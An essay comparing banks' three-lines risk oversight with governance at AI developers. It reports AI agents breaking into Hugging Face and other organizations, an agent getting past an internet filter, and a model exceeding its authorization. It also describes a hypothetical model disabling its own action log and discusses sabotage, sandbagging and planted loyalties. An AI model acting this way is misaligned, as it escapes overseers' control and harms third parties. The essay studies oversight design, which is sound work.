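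Junior staff in the second line were right about Archegos, but more senior risk officers gave them little support. The credit analyst who covered Archegos complained in the autumn of 2020 that the business's risk unit had lost everyone he would "trust to have a backbone". He and his supervisor pressed for higher margins and got Archegos onto the oversight committee's agenda. The investment bank's CRO approved the $50 million limit on potential exposure, though the bank's guidance allowed only $10 million for a client with Archegos's new rating. Risk managers also adopted the business's argument, writing that a sudden increase in margin could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship".

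Credit Suisse changed how it calculated potential exposure in January 2020, and afterward both the business and the risk staff doubted the figures for every client, so they had a reason to distrust that warning. But the stress scenarios showed the same danger. The business argued that the severe scenario did not suit a portfolio of large, easily traded stocks, but Archegos was over its limit even under the milder one.

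In March 2020, the hedge fund Malachite defaulted after exceeding similar limits on fixed margins, costing the bank $214 million. Internal audit examined the causes, and the bank set up the oversight committee in response. The same analyst had covered both Malachite and Archegos. Many of the auditors' lessons applied to Archegos, but the bank did not act on the most important ones in time.

The committee was to refer a client to the head of the investment bank only if its members could not agree, a weakness in its rules that few people would have noticed. The CRO and the business heads on the committee agreed, so the matter went no further. The earliest the group's CRO could recall hearing of Archegos was the evening of March 24, after Archegos had told the bank that it could not meet the next day's payments.

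The bank's best opportunity to prevent the loss was in September 2020. Archegos then had $7.1 billion of swaps with margins averaging 5.9 percent, or about $420 million. At the old rate of 20 percent, it would have owed $1.4 billion. The bank could have demanded the difference on three days' notice and, if Archegos refused, closed the swaps while prices were rising. Even in February 2021, another $3 billion of margin would have covered more than half of the eventual loss, if Archegos could have paid it.

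The investigators concluded that the bank had an adequate "architecture of risk controls and processes" but that people had failed to use it. This is hard to accept in full, because their own evidence shows that the committee's rule kept the problem away from senior executives and that the bank's risk committees worked with figures four to six weeks old. The critics in *Risk.net* found another gap.

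*Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* notes that American swap rules require a board or chief executive to review quarterly reports on risk exposure, and that the investigators did not discuss whether anyone at Credit Suisse had done so.

Credit Suisse dismissed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*. The bank also set strict time limits for correcting breaches.

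### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on March 10, 2023, in the largest American bank failure since 2008. It had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full, so customers rushed to withdraw them when the bank revealed a loss on bonds it had sold. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion.

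The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed SVB's failure, including its own part in it, and called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". Interest rate risk is one of the oldest risks in banking, and SVB's own measures had detected it. The bank had exceeded its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017.

In April 2022, SVB started to assume that its deposits would stay longer, which lowered its reported interest-rate risk even though its bonds were the same. Rising rates hurt a bank less if its depositors leave their money in place for years at low interest, because that cheap funding becomes more valuable as the bonds lose value. SVB had hired a consultant to produce a report that judged the deposits safer than the bank had previously thought, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*.

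The CRO, Laura Izurieta, stopped performing her role that same month. She left in October, and her successor, Kim Olson, started in December, according to Insurance Journal's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023). Nobody was fully in the role for about eight months, while the Federal Reserve raised interest rates from below 0.5 percent to above 4 percent. SVB had bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it did have a CRO, so the vacancy did not create the problem, but it made the problem harder to correct.

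Internal audit, the third line, did little to help. In May 2022, the Federal Reserve's examiners found serious weaknesses in SVB's board oversight, risk management and internal audit. They did not issue a finding about SVB's interest rate models until November. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. Michael Barr, who led the review, said that supervisors "did not force SVB to fix its problems, even as those problems worsened".

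In 2021, before rates rose, the bank could have sold long-term bonds or hedged them at little cost. If the board had insisted on the existing limits, the bank would have had to do one or the other.

SVB's failure offers evidence for both sides of the argument over how examiners should work. Its examiners wrote many findings about governance but were slow to act on the bonds, which supports the American agencies' view that supervision had drifted from financial risk toward process. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance on assessing both forward-looking risks and financial indicators. But the governance findings were accurate and came in May 2022, ten months before the failure, when an examiner who had to wait for evidence of financial harm would have had less to report.

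### How the checks failed

| Cause | JPMorgan Chase | Wells Fargo | Credit Suisse | Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits breached without consequence | More than 330 breaches in four months | The problem did not involve risk limits | Breaches almost every week from July 2020 | Breaches on and off from 2017 |
| A changed risk measure | New model halves value at risk | No | Milder stress scenario | Deposits assumed to stay longer |
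| Risk staff deferring to the business | Yes | Yes, according to the OCC | Yes, at senior levels | Less clear |
| Decentralized risk officers | Partly; the investment office had its own | Yes | Partly; the business had its own risk unit | No |
| Vacant CRO post | No, though the investment office had no CRO until early 2012 | No | No | For about eight months |
| Audit that found faults without forcing repair | Audit criticism came after trading stopped | Investigators' 2004 memo led to little | Yes, after Malachite | Audit was itself weak |
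| Slow supervisors | Yes | Yes | Not examined in the bank's report | Yes |

The OCC's own 2017 review of its supervision of Wells Fargo found that examiners in 2010 had asked Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints but had no record of investigating further.

Three of the four banks changed the way they measured a risk after the old measure exceeded its limit. A bank sometimes has good reason to replace a model, and JPMorgan's reviewers and SVB's consultant both approved the change. But the timing should make a board suspicious, because the people who want to keep a position that has breached its limit have the strongest reason to prefer a new measure.

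### Model, application or supervisors

SVB's failure is the least informative about the three lines model, since the bank had no full-time head of its second line during the most important months. The bank applied the model badly, and supervisors saw the weaknesses but did not insist that it fix them. Wells Fargo also applied the model badly, because a risk officer there depended on the business she oversaw and so lacked the independence the model calls for. But supervisors share the blame, since this structure was common and visible to the OCC.

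JPMorgan's losses, too, came mostly from a failure to apply the model. The limits gave warning, and the bank had the authority to cut the positions. The losses also came two years before the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote their current rules on risk officers.

Credit Suisse is the most damaging case against the model. It had a risk unit in the business, an independent credit risk department with its own limits, and auditors who had just examined a similar loss. No executive had to overrule the CRO, because senior risk officers had come to share the business's view of the client. Arndorfer and Minto had warned that this could happen to risk staff who deal with managers every day. Protecting the CRO's job and pay would not have helped much, since those protections help only an officer who wants to object.

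The same is true of rules that require risk officers to report disagreements to the board. They would have helped Antoncic at Lehman, but the officers at Credit Suisse who were senior enough to report a disagreement had none to report. A bank could close this gap by making some reports automatic. If Credit Suisse had been required to report any breach lasting more than 30 days to its board, the directors would have heard about Archegos by the summer of 2020, whatever their managers thought of it. The rule would also have to cover increases in limits and changes in how risk is measured, because managers could otherwise use them to end a breach on paper before the 30 days were up.

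Such a rule would add to the paperwork that directors already complain about. A large bank may have hundreds of small breaches at any time, so the board would need to see only the largest, and someone would have to decide which those were.

### Losses that risk officers prevented

We know about these four cases because the banks' checks failed. When a risk officer stops a bad trade, there is no loss to investigate, and the bank rarely tells outsiders about it. The recorded examples of successful checks, such as Goldman Sachs's retreat from mortgages and the insurer that limited its guaranteed policies, come mostly from insiders or from researchers who happened to be present.

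Archegos held similar positions at several banks at once, which allows an unusual comparison between them. It told Credit Suisse that its other banks charged higher margins and adjusted them as the portfolio changed. Most of those banks lost far less than Credit Suisse. Stricter margins probably explain part of the difference, but the banks also had positions of different sizes, and some sold faster once Archegos defaulted. Nobody has published a comparison that separates these causes.

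The other banks' caution may have added to Credit Suisse's losses. In the two weeks before the default, Archegos opened $1.48 billion of new positions there, and the investigators thought it might have moved some or all of them from banks whose margin requirements had risen. A check at one bank can therefore shift risk to a competitor with weaker checks, so counting the losses prevented at the first bank would overstate the benefit to the financial system.

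If Credit Suisse's analyst had persuaded the bank to restore the 20 percent margin in September 2020, he would have found it hard to prove his worth. Had Archegos then taken its business elsewhere, his colleagues could have pointed to the fees he had cost them while its portfolio kept rising for another six months. Only the default in March 2021 would have shown that he was right, and there would have been no default if Archegos had reduced its positions in time.

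## AI developers: the risk oversight they have and the proposals to add to it

AI developers have adopted much less of this system than banks. When Schuett proposed the three lines model for them, he found no public sign that any leading developer used it. The large technology companies had internal auditors, but they often neglected AI's risks to society. Research companies such as OpenAI usually had no internal audit team.

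### Schuett's proposal, line by line

The first line would be the people who build and sell AI. The person responsible for a project's risks would be its lead researcher at a research company, or the product manager at a large technology company. Schuett would usually also make one executive above them responsible, such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientist, because splitting responsibility between two people can weaken it. The first line would test models for dangerous abilities, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, train models to refuse harmful requests, and guard against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

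The second line would be a risk management unit under a CRO, together with the legal and compliance staff. It would help researchers with methods they don't know and challenge their conclusions. The CRO would be the one person accountable for the whole process and would report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Lawyers who only advise would belong to the second line, but those responsible for making sure the company obeys the law would belong to the first.

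Many developers already have teams for technical safety, ethics and policy. Schuett advises companies generally not to use these teams as the second line, because the people in them rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. A safety team would also be reviewing its own work if it designed the filter for questions about pathogens and then decided whether the filter was good enough for release. But keeping safety researchers out of the second line has a drawback, since few other people know enough to find the flaws in their tests.

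Internal auditors would be the third line. They would interview research leads, sit in on development meetings, and hire outside testers to look for dangers the other two lines had missed. They would also review the safety framework, the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. As at a bank, they would report to the board.

A research team that can choose its own test can stay below a risk threshold, just as a trading desk that chooses its own model can stay within its risk limit. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks until it has working safeguards. The research lead tests the model and reports that it isn't capable enough to need them. The CRO's staff notice that the testers gave it only 20 minutes per task. They repeat the tests with 10 hours per task, and the model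 succeeds, so the company has to add safeguards or delay the release. Months later, the auditors check who chose the 20-minute limit and whether the board saw both results.

Schuett admits that little evidence supports his proposal, and he calls his discussion theoretical. Good studies are lacking in every industry, and he warns that results from banks might not carry over, because AI companies do much more research and AI poses a broader range of risks than most products. In his view, one of the best arguments for the model is that auditors would catch practices that look good on paper but don't work. He gives little weight to some other benefits, such as making it easier to hire risk managers.

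### Adding internal auditors

Schuett (2024) makes a longer case for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He argues for an independent unit like the one at a bank. A researcher who checks a colleague's safety tests is not an internal auditor in this sense, because both may report to the same boss.

Schuett expects internal auditors to find risk practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. An employee who thinks the chief executive is ignoring a test result could then tell someone who does not work for the chief executive. But Schuett also says that audits slow work down, that senior managers can win the auditors over, and that the benefits depend on how good the individual auditors are. He still thinks developers should take this step, even though it may not be enough.

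*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three subjects that internal auditors would examine.

| Subject of the audit | Example of a question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests show what it can really do? | It needs scarce experts, and its findings soon go out of date. |
| The systems around the model | Would anyone notice a theft of the weights, and could they stop it? | It doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. |
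| Governance | Did the right people decide, with the right information? | The decisions can look sound while the technical controls fail. |

Their example of the last weakness is Equifax, the American credit bureau. It had written risk registers and incident procedures but failed to fix a known software flaw, which attackers exploited in 2017.

Companies in most industries audit their riskiest areas about once a year. Major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, according to figures Gomez and colleagues cite, so a developer could release three more models before the next annual audit. Gomez and colleagues consider yearly audits suitable for governance, which changes slowly. For surprises, such as a release without the required safety approval, they recommend quick reviews that take six to eight weeks, or about half the time between two releases.

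Access is harder to arrange than timing, because an auditor who can see a model's weights and training methods could leak them. Gomez and colleagues favor a head of audit who works for the company and brings in outside specialists, so that only employees handle the most sensitive material. They cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This protects secrets, but it lets the company choose what the reviewer sees, as if a bank's traders chose what to show its risk manager.

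Gomez and colleagues base their comparison on auditing standards and experience in other industries. They did not test any of the designs at an AI developer.

### Outside audits at four levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" differ in how much the auditors can see and how confident they can be in their conclusions.

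At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks on one AI system. They can query several versions of the model and see limited private information about the system and the decisions behind it. At level 2, they spend months or longer and also examine the company's wider practices. They can interview staff in several departments and read unredacted safety cases, which are a developer's written arguments that a system is safe. They can also see records of past incidents, governance decisions and the use of computing power. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 would give still more confidence, but applying the highest levels will require further technical work.

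The computing records would be particularly useful. If a company announced that it had paused training its largest model, an auditor at level 2 could use them to check whether the chips assigned to that model were idle or being used for something else. An auditor who can only send questions to the finished model could not check this.

The proposal also covers internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before any public release. An audit that started only when a product went on sale would miss this period. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that audits could become a checkbox exercise and that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a fall in quality. Schuett adds that outside auditors may lack context, companies may not want to share secrets with them, and most audits cover a single point in time. He therefore wants outside auditors to supplement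 internal auditors rather than replace them.

Developers have recently offered to accept outside scrutiny that is closer to permanent. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Such evaluators would see more than visitors do, but they could also come to share the company's views, as senior risk officers at Credit Suisse came to share the business side's view of Archegos.

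### What developers have now

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on their risk governance and found a median score of 20 percent. None had a central unit coordinating all its AI risk management. Eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven for internal audit. These scores are based on the developers' safety frameworks, so a company with good auditors could still score zero if it never mentions them.

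The same companies are much more willing to promise to stop developing or deploying a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of 12 developers' policies include conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight include conditions for halting its development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both kinds of condition. The table shows who would carry out such promises at these three companies, and gives dates for arrangements that may have changed since.

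| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses risk | Its staff, who publish Risk Reports | Its staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Its staff, who test models against "Critical Capability Levels" |
| Who can stop training or a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Company leadership; a board committee can delay a release | Internal governance councils (early 2025 framework) |
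| Who appoints and removes them | The 2025 policy set no rule for the officer. | Leadership appoints the advisory group (2023 framework). | The framework does not say. |
| Who audits | Outside reviewers of some Risk Reports | Outside evaluators test some models. | Parent company Alphabet has internal auditors, but how far they cover AI risk is not public. |

#### Anthropic

Anthropic comes closest to having a CRO. The May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure it followed the policy. Under that edition, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, which is more authority than bank rules give a CRO.

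*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic 75 percent for its risk officer, the highest score for that role, but finds it unclear whether the officer belongs to the first line or the second. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. In Schuett's scheme, the chief scientist is one of the executives who could head the first line. Kaplan probably understood the models better than any outside risk manager would have, but he was overseeing risks that his own research created.

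Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief it regularly. Approving the reviewers gives the trust some control over who checks the company's work, a power that bank rules give to the board's audit committee. But the trust can't order a pause itself, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without its consent.

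An episode from 2024 shows why the choice of reviewer matters. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic disclosed these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. It also extended the deadline to six months so that staff would not rush the tests. The extension may well have been sensible, but Anthropic granted it to itself after missing the original deadline.

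#### OpenAI

OpenAI gives the work of a risk officer to its Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several parts of the company. According to OpenAI (2025), the group evaluates risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets leadership approve or reject those recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

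METR notes that the advisory group approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a model could cause severe harm and are the basis for the company's capability thresholds. This is the one power the group has of its own. It lets the group influence what counts as dangerous, but the group can't block the release of even a dangerous model.

OpenAI created its board safety committee in May 2024 and said that September that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware preserved this authority when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. None of the bank rules described earlier requires anyone below the full board to have a veto like this. However, the advisory group sends its recommendations to the executives, so the committee needs its own way of learning when the executives have rejected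 one.

#### Google DeepMind

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework assigned decisions to councils within Google DeepMind and Google. A model that reached a dangerous capability level could go on general release only after the appropriate council accepted the argument that it was safe. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, led one of these councils, the AGI Safety Council. A council makes it harder for one person to approve a model alone, but these councils were made up of company insiders, and outsiders can't tell how often they have withheld approval.

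### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the three lines. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Its eighth commitment divides responsibility for severe risks among four parties. A board committee oversees the risks, and managers own them. An executive such as a CRO, who must not also run research or product development, supports and monitors the managers' work. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the process works.

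A developer whose risk officer also runs research would therefore need to give the monitoring role to someone else. But as Gomez and colleagues point out, the code lets companies choose how to organize the assurance work and who performs it. Unlike the bank rules, it also doesn't require the board to approve a risk officer's dismissal.

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Its central duty, as quoted by METR, is to "write, implement, comply with" the framework. The company must describe its internal governance, its use of outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. It chooses these arrangements itself, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company fails to follow them.

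This gives companies a reason to promise little in the document that the law covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), released in May, is its official framework under the California law. Its *Preparedness Framework* remains a separate document that can go beyond legal requirements. Likewise, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves California's requirements to "separate compliance frameworks". Companies have good reasons to keep the documents separate, since a voluntary policy can use stricter definitions than the law and change faster. But a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy will be harder for California to enforce.

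In the legal document, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. A regulator could punish the company for ignoring its own conclusion that a model was too dangerous, but would find it much harder to argue that OpenAI should have reached that conclusion.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). An office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will oversee the developers. Illinois has a law that goes beyond disclosure to cover audits.

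The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. These are also parts of the bank model, but nobody can take a company to court for ignoring them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

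Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. A bank supervisor can demand records and order changes. Unless Congress or an agency gives Clayton similar powers over AI developers, he will have to rely on persuasion.

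### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic explains that overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is close to Bouvard and Lee's model, in which a firm that checks its trades when others don't almost always gets to them too late. They proposed a mandatory standard for every firm, and Anthropic likewise wants third parties to decide whether each developer's safety arguments are good enough. For now, some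 of Anthropic's commitments apply only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company in Anthropic's position, because pausing costs a developer revenue whether or not its competitors are careless. Anthropic writes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before anything forced it to.

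The withdrawal also weakens anyone inside the company who wants to stop a model. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. But a risk officer who could have told the chief executive that the old policy required the company to stop may now have to persuade him that it should.

Under the original 2023 policy, changes needed approval from Anthropic's board after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could not block them. Anthropic has since revised the policy often. Six versions were in force at different times between January and July 2026, so an auditor checking whether the company had kept its promises that year would have to work out which promises applied on which day.

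### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to a METR investigation published in August. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The paused training was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28.

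OpenAI was also preparing to release a model called Astra. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on evaluations over the previous few days. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On September 3 OpenAI began releasing a version of the model that refuses advanced cyber requests to selected customers.

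In another incident, on September 20, an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

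A few days later, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

Anthropic had similar trouble, disclosing in late July that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, says the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

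These pauses count in the companies' favor. Lehman's executives raised their risk limit when they exceeded it, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's executives stopped valuable work while racing competitors. But most of the pauses came after an agent had already escaped or attacked someone. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that the checks can work, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before the public had the model. Even then, the company had strong reasons to be careful, since a US senator had opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack earlier that month.

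The announcements present all of these as decisions by the companies. Under OpenAI's framework, such decisions belonged to its leadership. The Safety Advisory Group could have recommended each pause but could not have overruled Altman if he had refused. The board's Safety and Security Committee could have delayed the release of Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra. The public accounts don't show whether the committee pressed for either decision or only learned of it.

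At Anthropic, the trust could have asked for an outside review, and the directors could have ordered the executives to stop. Under the 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer had a formal say in training decisions, but he shared it with the chief executive and had no published protection against being replaced.

The same people decide when to start again. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but did not say that anyone outside the company would have to agree.

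## What the bank model would and would not secure at an AGI developer

An AGI developer may take its largest risks before it releases anything. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, predicts that developers will use the most advanced future systems inside their own companies first. Such a system might write the code for its successor, generate training data or run safety tests. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that the system could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successor's training data if it pursued goals its developers had not intended.

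Tests before a public release come too late to prevent this. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) observes that such tests suit cars and toys, whose main danger is to the customer. Outsiders also have few ways of noticing trouble. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), they learn about a company's internal use only when the company chooses to disclose it. California now requires quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks that developers find in their internal use, but the law doesn't specify what the summaries must include about the deployments themselves.

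### One internal deployment, step by step

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can do several days of research without help. The head of research wants to put 5,000 copies to work on the code for the next model, starting on Monday. Waiting would slow the researchers down. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive on average with an internal model called Mythos Preview. At that rate, researchers who waited a month would lose three months of extra work.

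The model switched off the log of its own actions in 4 of 1,000 test runs. The head of research blames a badly worded instruction, which his team has since corrected. The CRO's staff read the transcripts and find that the instruction was missing from one of the four runs. The CRO asks the developer either to test for two more months or to start with 50 copies that cannot change the training code.

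If the developer had copied the bank rules, power over the decision would look like this:

| Step | Who holds the information | Who can object | Who can stop it | Who can remove the objector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff test the model | The researchers who run the tests | Any researcher | The head of research | The head of research |
| Risk staff review the tests | The researchers, and the risk staff as far as the researchers share it | The CRO | The chief executive | The board, usually at the chief executive's request |
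| The board risk committee hears the dispute | Directors, through papers from the chief executive and the CRO | Any director | The board | Whoever elects the directors |
| Internal auditors review the decision | The auditors, who have a right to all records | The head of audit | The chief executive or the board, but the model is already at work | The board |

The chief executive sides with the head of research, and the CRO appeals to the risk committee, which meets in three weeks. The bank rules don't require the business to wait for the directors. By the time they meet, 5,000 copies of the model running day and night have done about 2.5 million hours of work, roughly what 1,250 people do in a year. A bank that bought the wrong bonds could sell them at a loss, but the developer would have to search three weeks of code for anything the model had slipped into it.

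The developer could avoid this by holding the board's vote first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes such a rule for a project run by the US government. Technical staff would have to present a safety case before any internal deployment, and again before the model got access to new systems or data. Work could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed. A private company could adopt the same rule, but its directors would still need to understand the evidence and be willing to vote against the chief executive's wishes.

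### Where the three lines would probably help

A CRO would make it less likely that a risk has no owner. Schuett describes how two teams can each assume the other is handling a problem, and how nobody may be responsible for a danger spread across the company. In May 2026, OpenAI engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic from the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), they understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A risk officer whose job was to follow up such sightings might have connected them sooner.

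A company could also fix gaps in responsibility without building three lines. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a register in which every AI agent has a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. This would be cheaper, and it would avoid the danger that researchers relax because someone else is in charge of risk. But an agent's owner may be too busy to watch it, so somebody still has to check the owners. Nobody knows how much harm the register would prevent, since Schuett found no public data on how many AI incidents come from gaps in responsibility.

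The three lines should also make it harder to keep bad news from the board. Outside directors work part time and learn most of what they know about the company from executives. In the example, the head of audit could show them the transcript that the head of research had explained away. But Schuett cites complaints from other industries that auditors intervene too late. Senior risk officers may also agree with the business, as they did at Credit Suisse.

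Automatic reports would help with both problems. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical staff to report at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. She would set the reporting thresholds well below those for a pause, so that directors hear about a danger while they still have time to think. If the list included switching off a log, the directors would have learned of the four runs whatever the CRO thought of them.

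Commercial pressure is the third problem that the bank model could ease. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Those incentives are large. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026. A CRO whose pay doesn't depend on the next model would be one of the few senior people who could recommend a delay without losing money.

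The best reply is that less careful competitors would carry on, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pledge to pause. This is a serious objection to pausing over dangers that every developer's models share, but a much weaker one when the danger is a defect in the company's own model. A developer whose code has been sabotaged is worse off whatever its competitors do, so its executives have a selfish reason to listen.

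### When the chief executive is the danger

The bank rules are designed for a chief executive who may take too much risk but doesn't want the bank to fail. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers a leader who wants to use AI to seize control of a country, and describes heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely to try. The AI systems it discusses would surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

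A leader could replace employees with AI systems that obey only him, or keep the most powerful AI abilities for himself. He could also have the company's AI systems build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones until some of them were running military equipment.

The three lines would give little protection against the chief executive. The head of research works for him, and the CRO probably got her job on his recommendation. The head of audit answers to the board, but that doesn't help if he controls the board or the directors share his aims.

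Today a leader with such plans would still need many accomplices, any of whom could refuse and tell someone. Automation would weaken this informal check, which doesn't appear on any organization chart. Suppose a secret change to a model takes ten engineers, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing and telling someone. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If AI systems that always comply take over eight of the jobs, the chance rises to 0.8^2, or 64 percent.

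Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards but still expects them to help. The leader could not remove government oversight alone, and would find it harder to abolish a safeguard that imposes little burden and that everyone understands. Some leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. This last point is the best argument for the three lines, because routine checks set up years earlier could keep the opportunity from arising.

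Auditors could test several of the controls that Forethought recommends without judging anyone's motives. Different teams would run different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. The company would also compute a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several places, so that anyone could later check whether someone had altered the model. These controls slow work down, and they have to constrain even the most senior executives. An auditor whom those executives can dismiss is poorly placed to check whether the controls constrain them.

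### How far AGI developers differ from banks

Developers have only a few years of incidents to learn from. Banks have long records of defaults and market crashes, though these help less than they might seem to, because the losses that ruin banks are often new too, as the subprime losses were. Developers have a further problem because a model, unlike a bond, may be able to tell when someone is testing it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities or hide its real aims.

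Developers also lack a common unit of risk. A bank can add up its possible losses in dollars and compare the total with its capital, but nobody can add the risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen to the risk that it sabotages code. Hastings-Woodhouse points to nuclear regulators, who require reactor designs to have an expected rate of less than one large core meltdown in 10,000 years. She wants the board of an AGI project to set similar thresholds, but accepts that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

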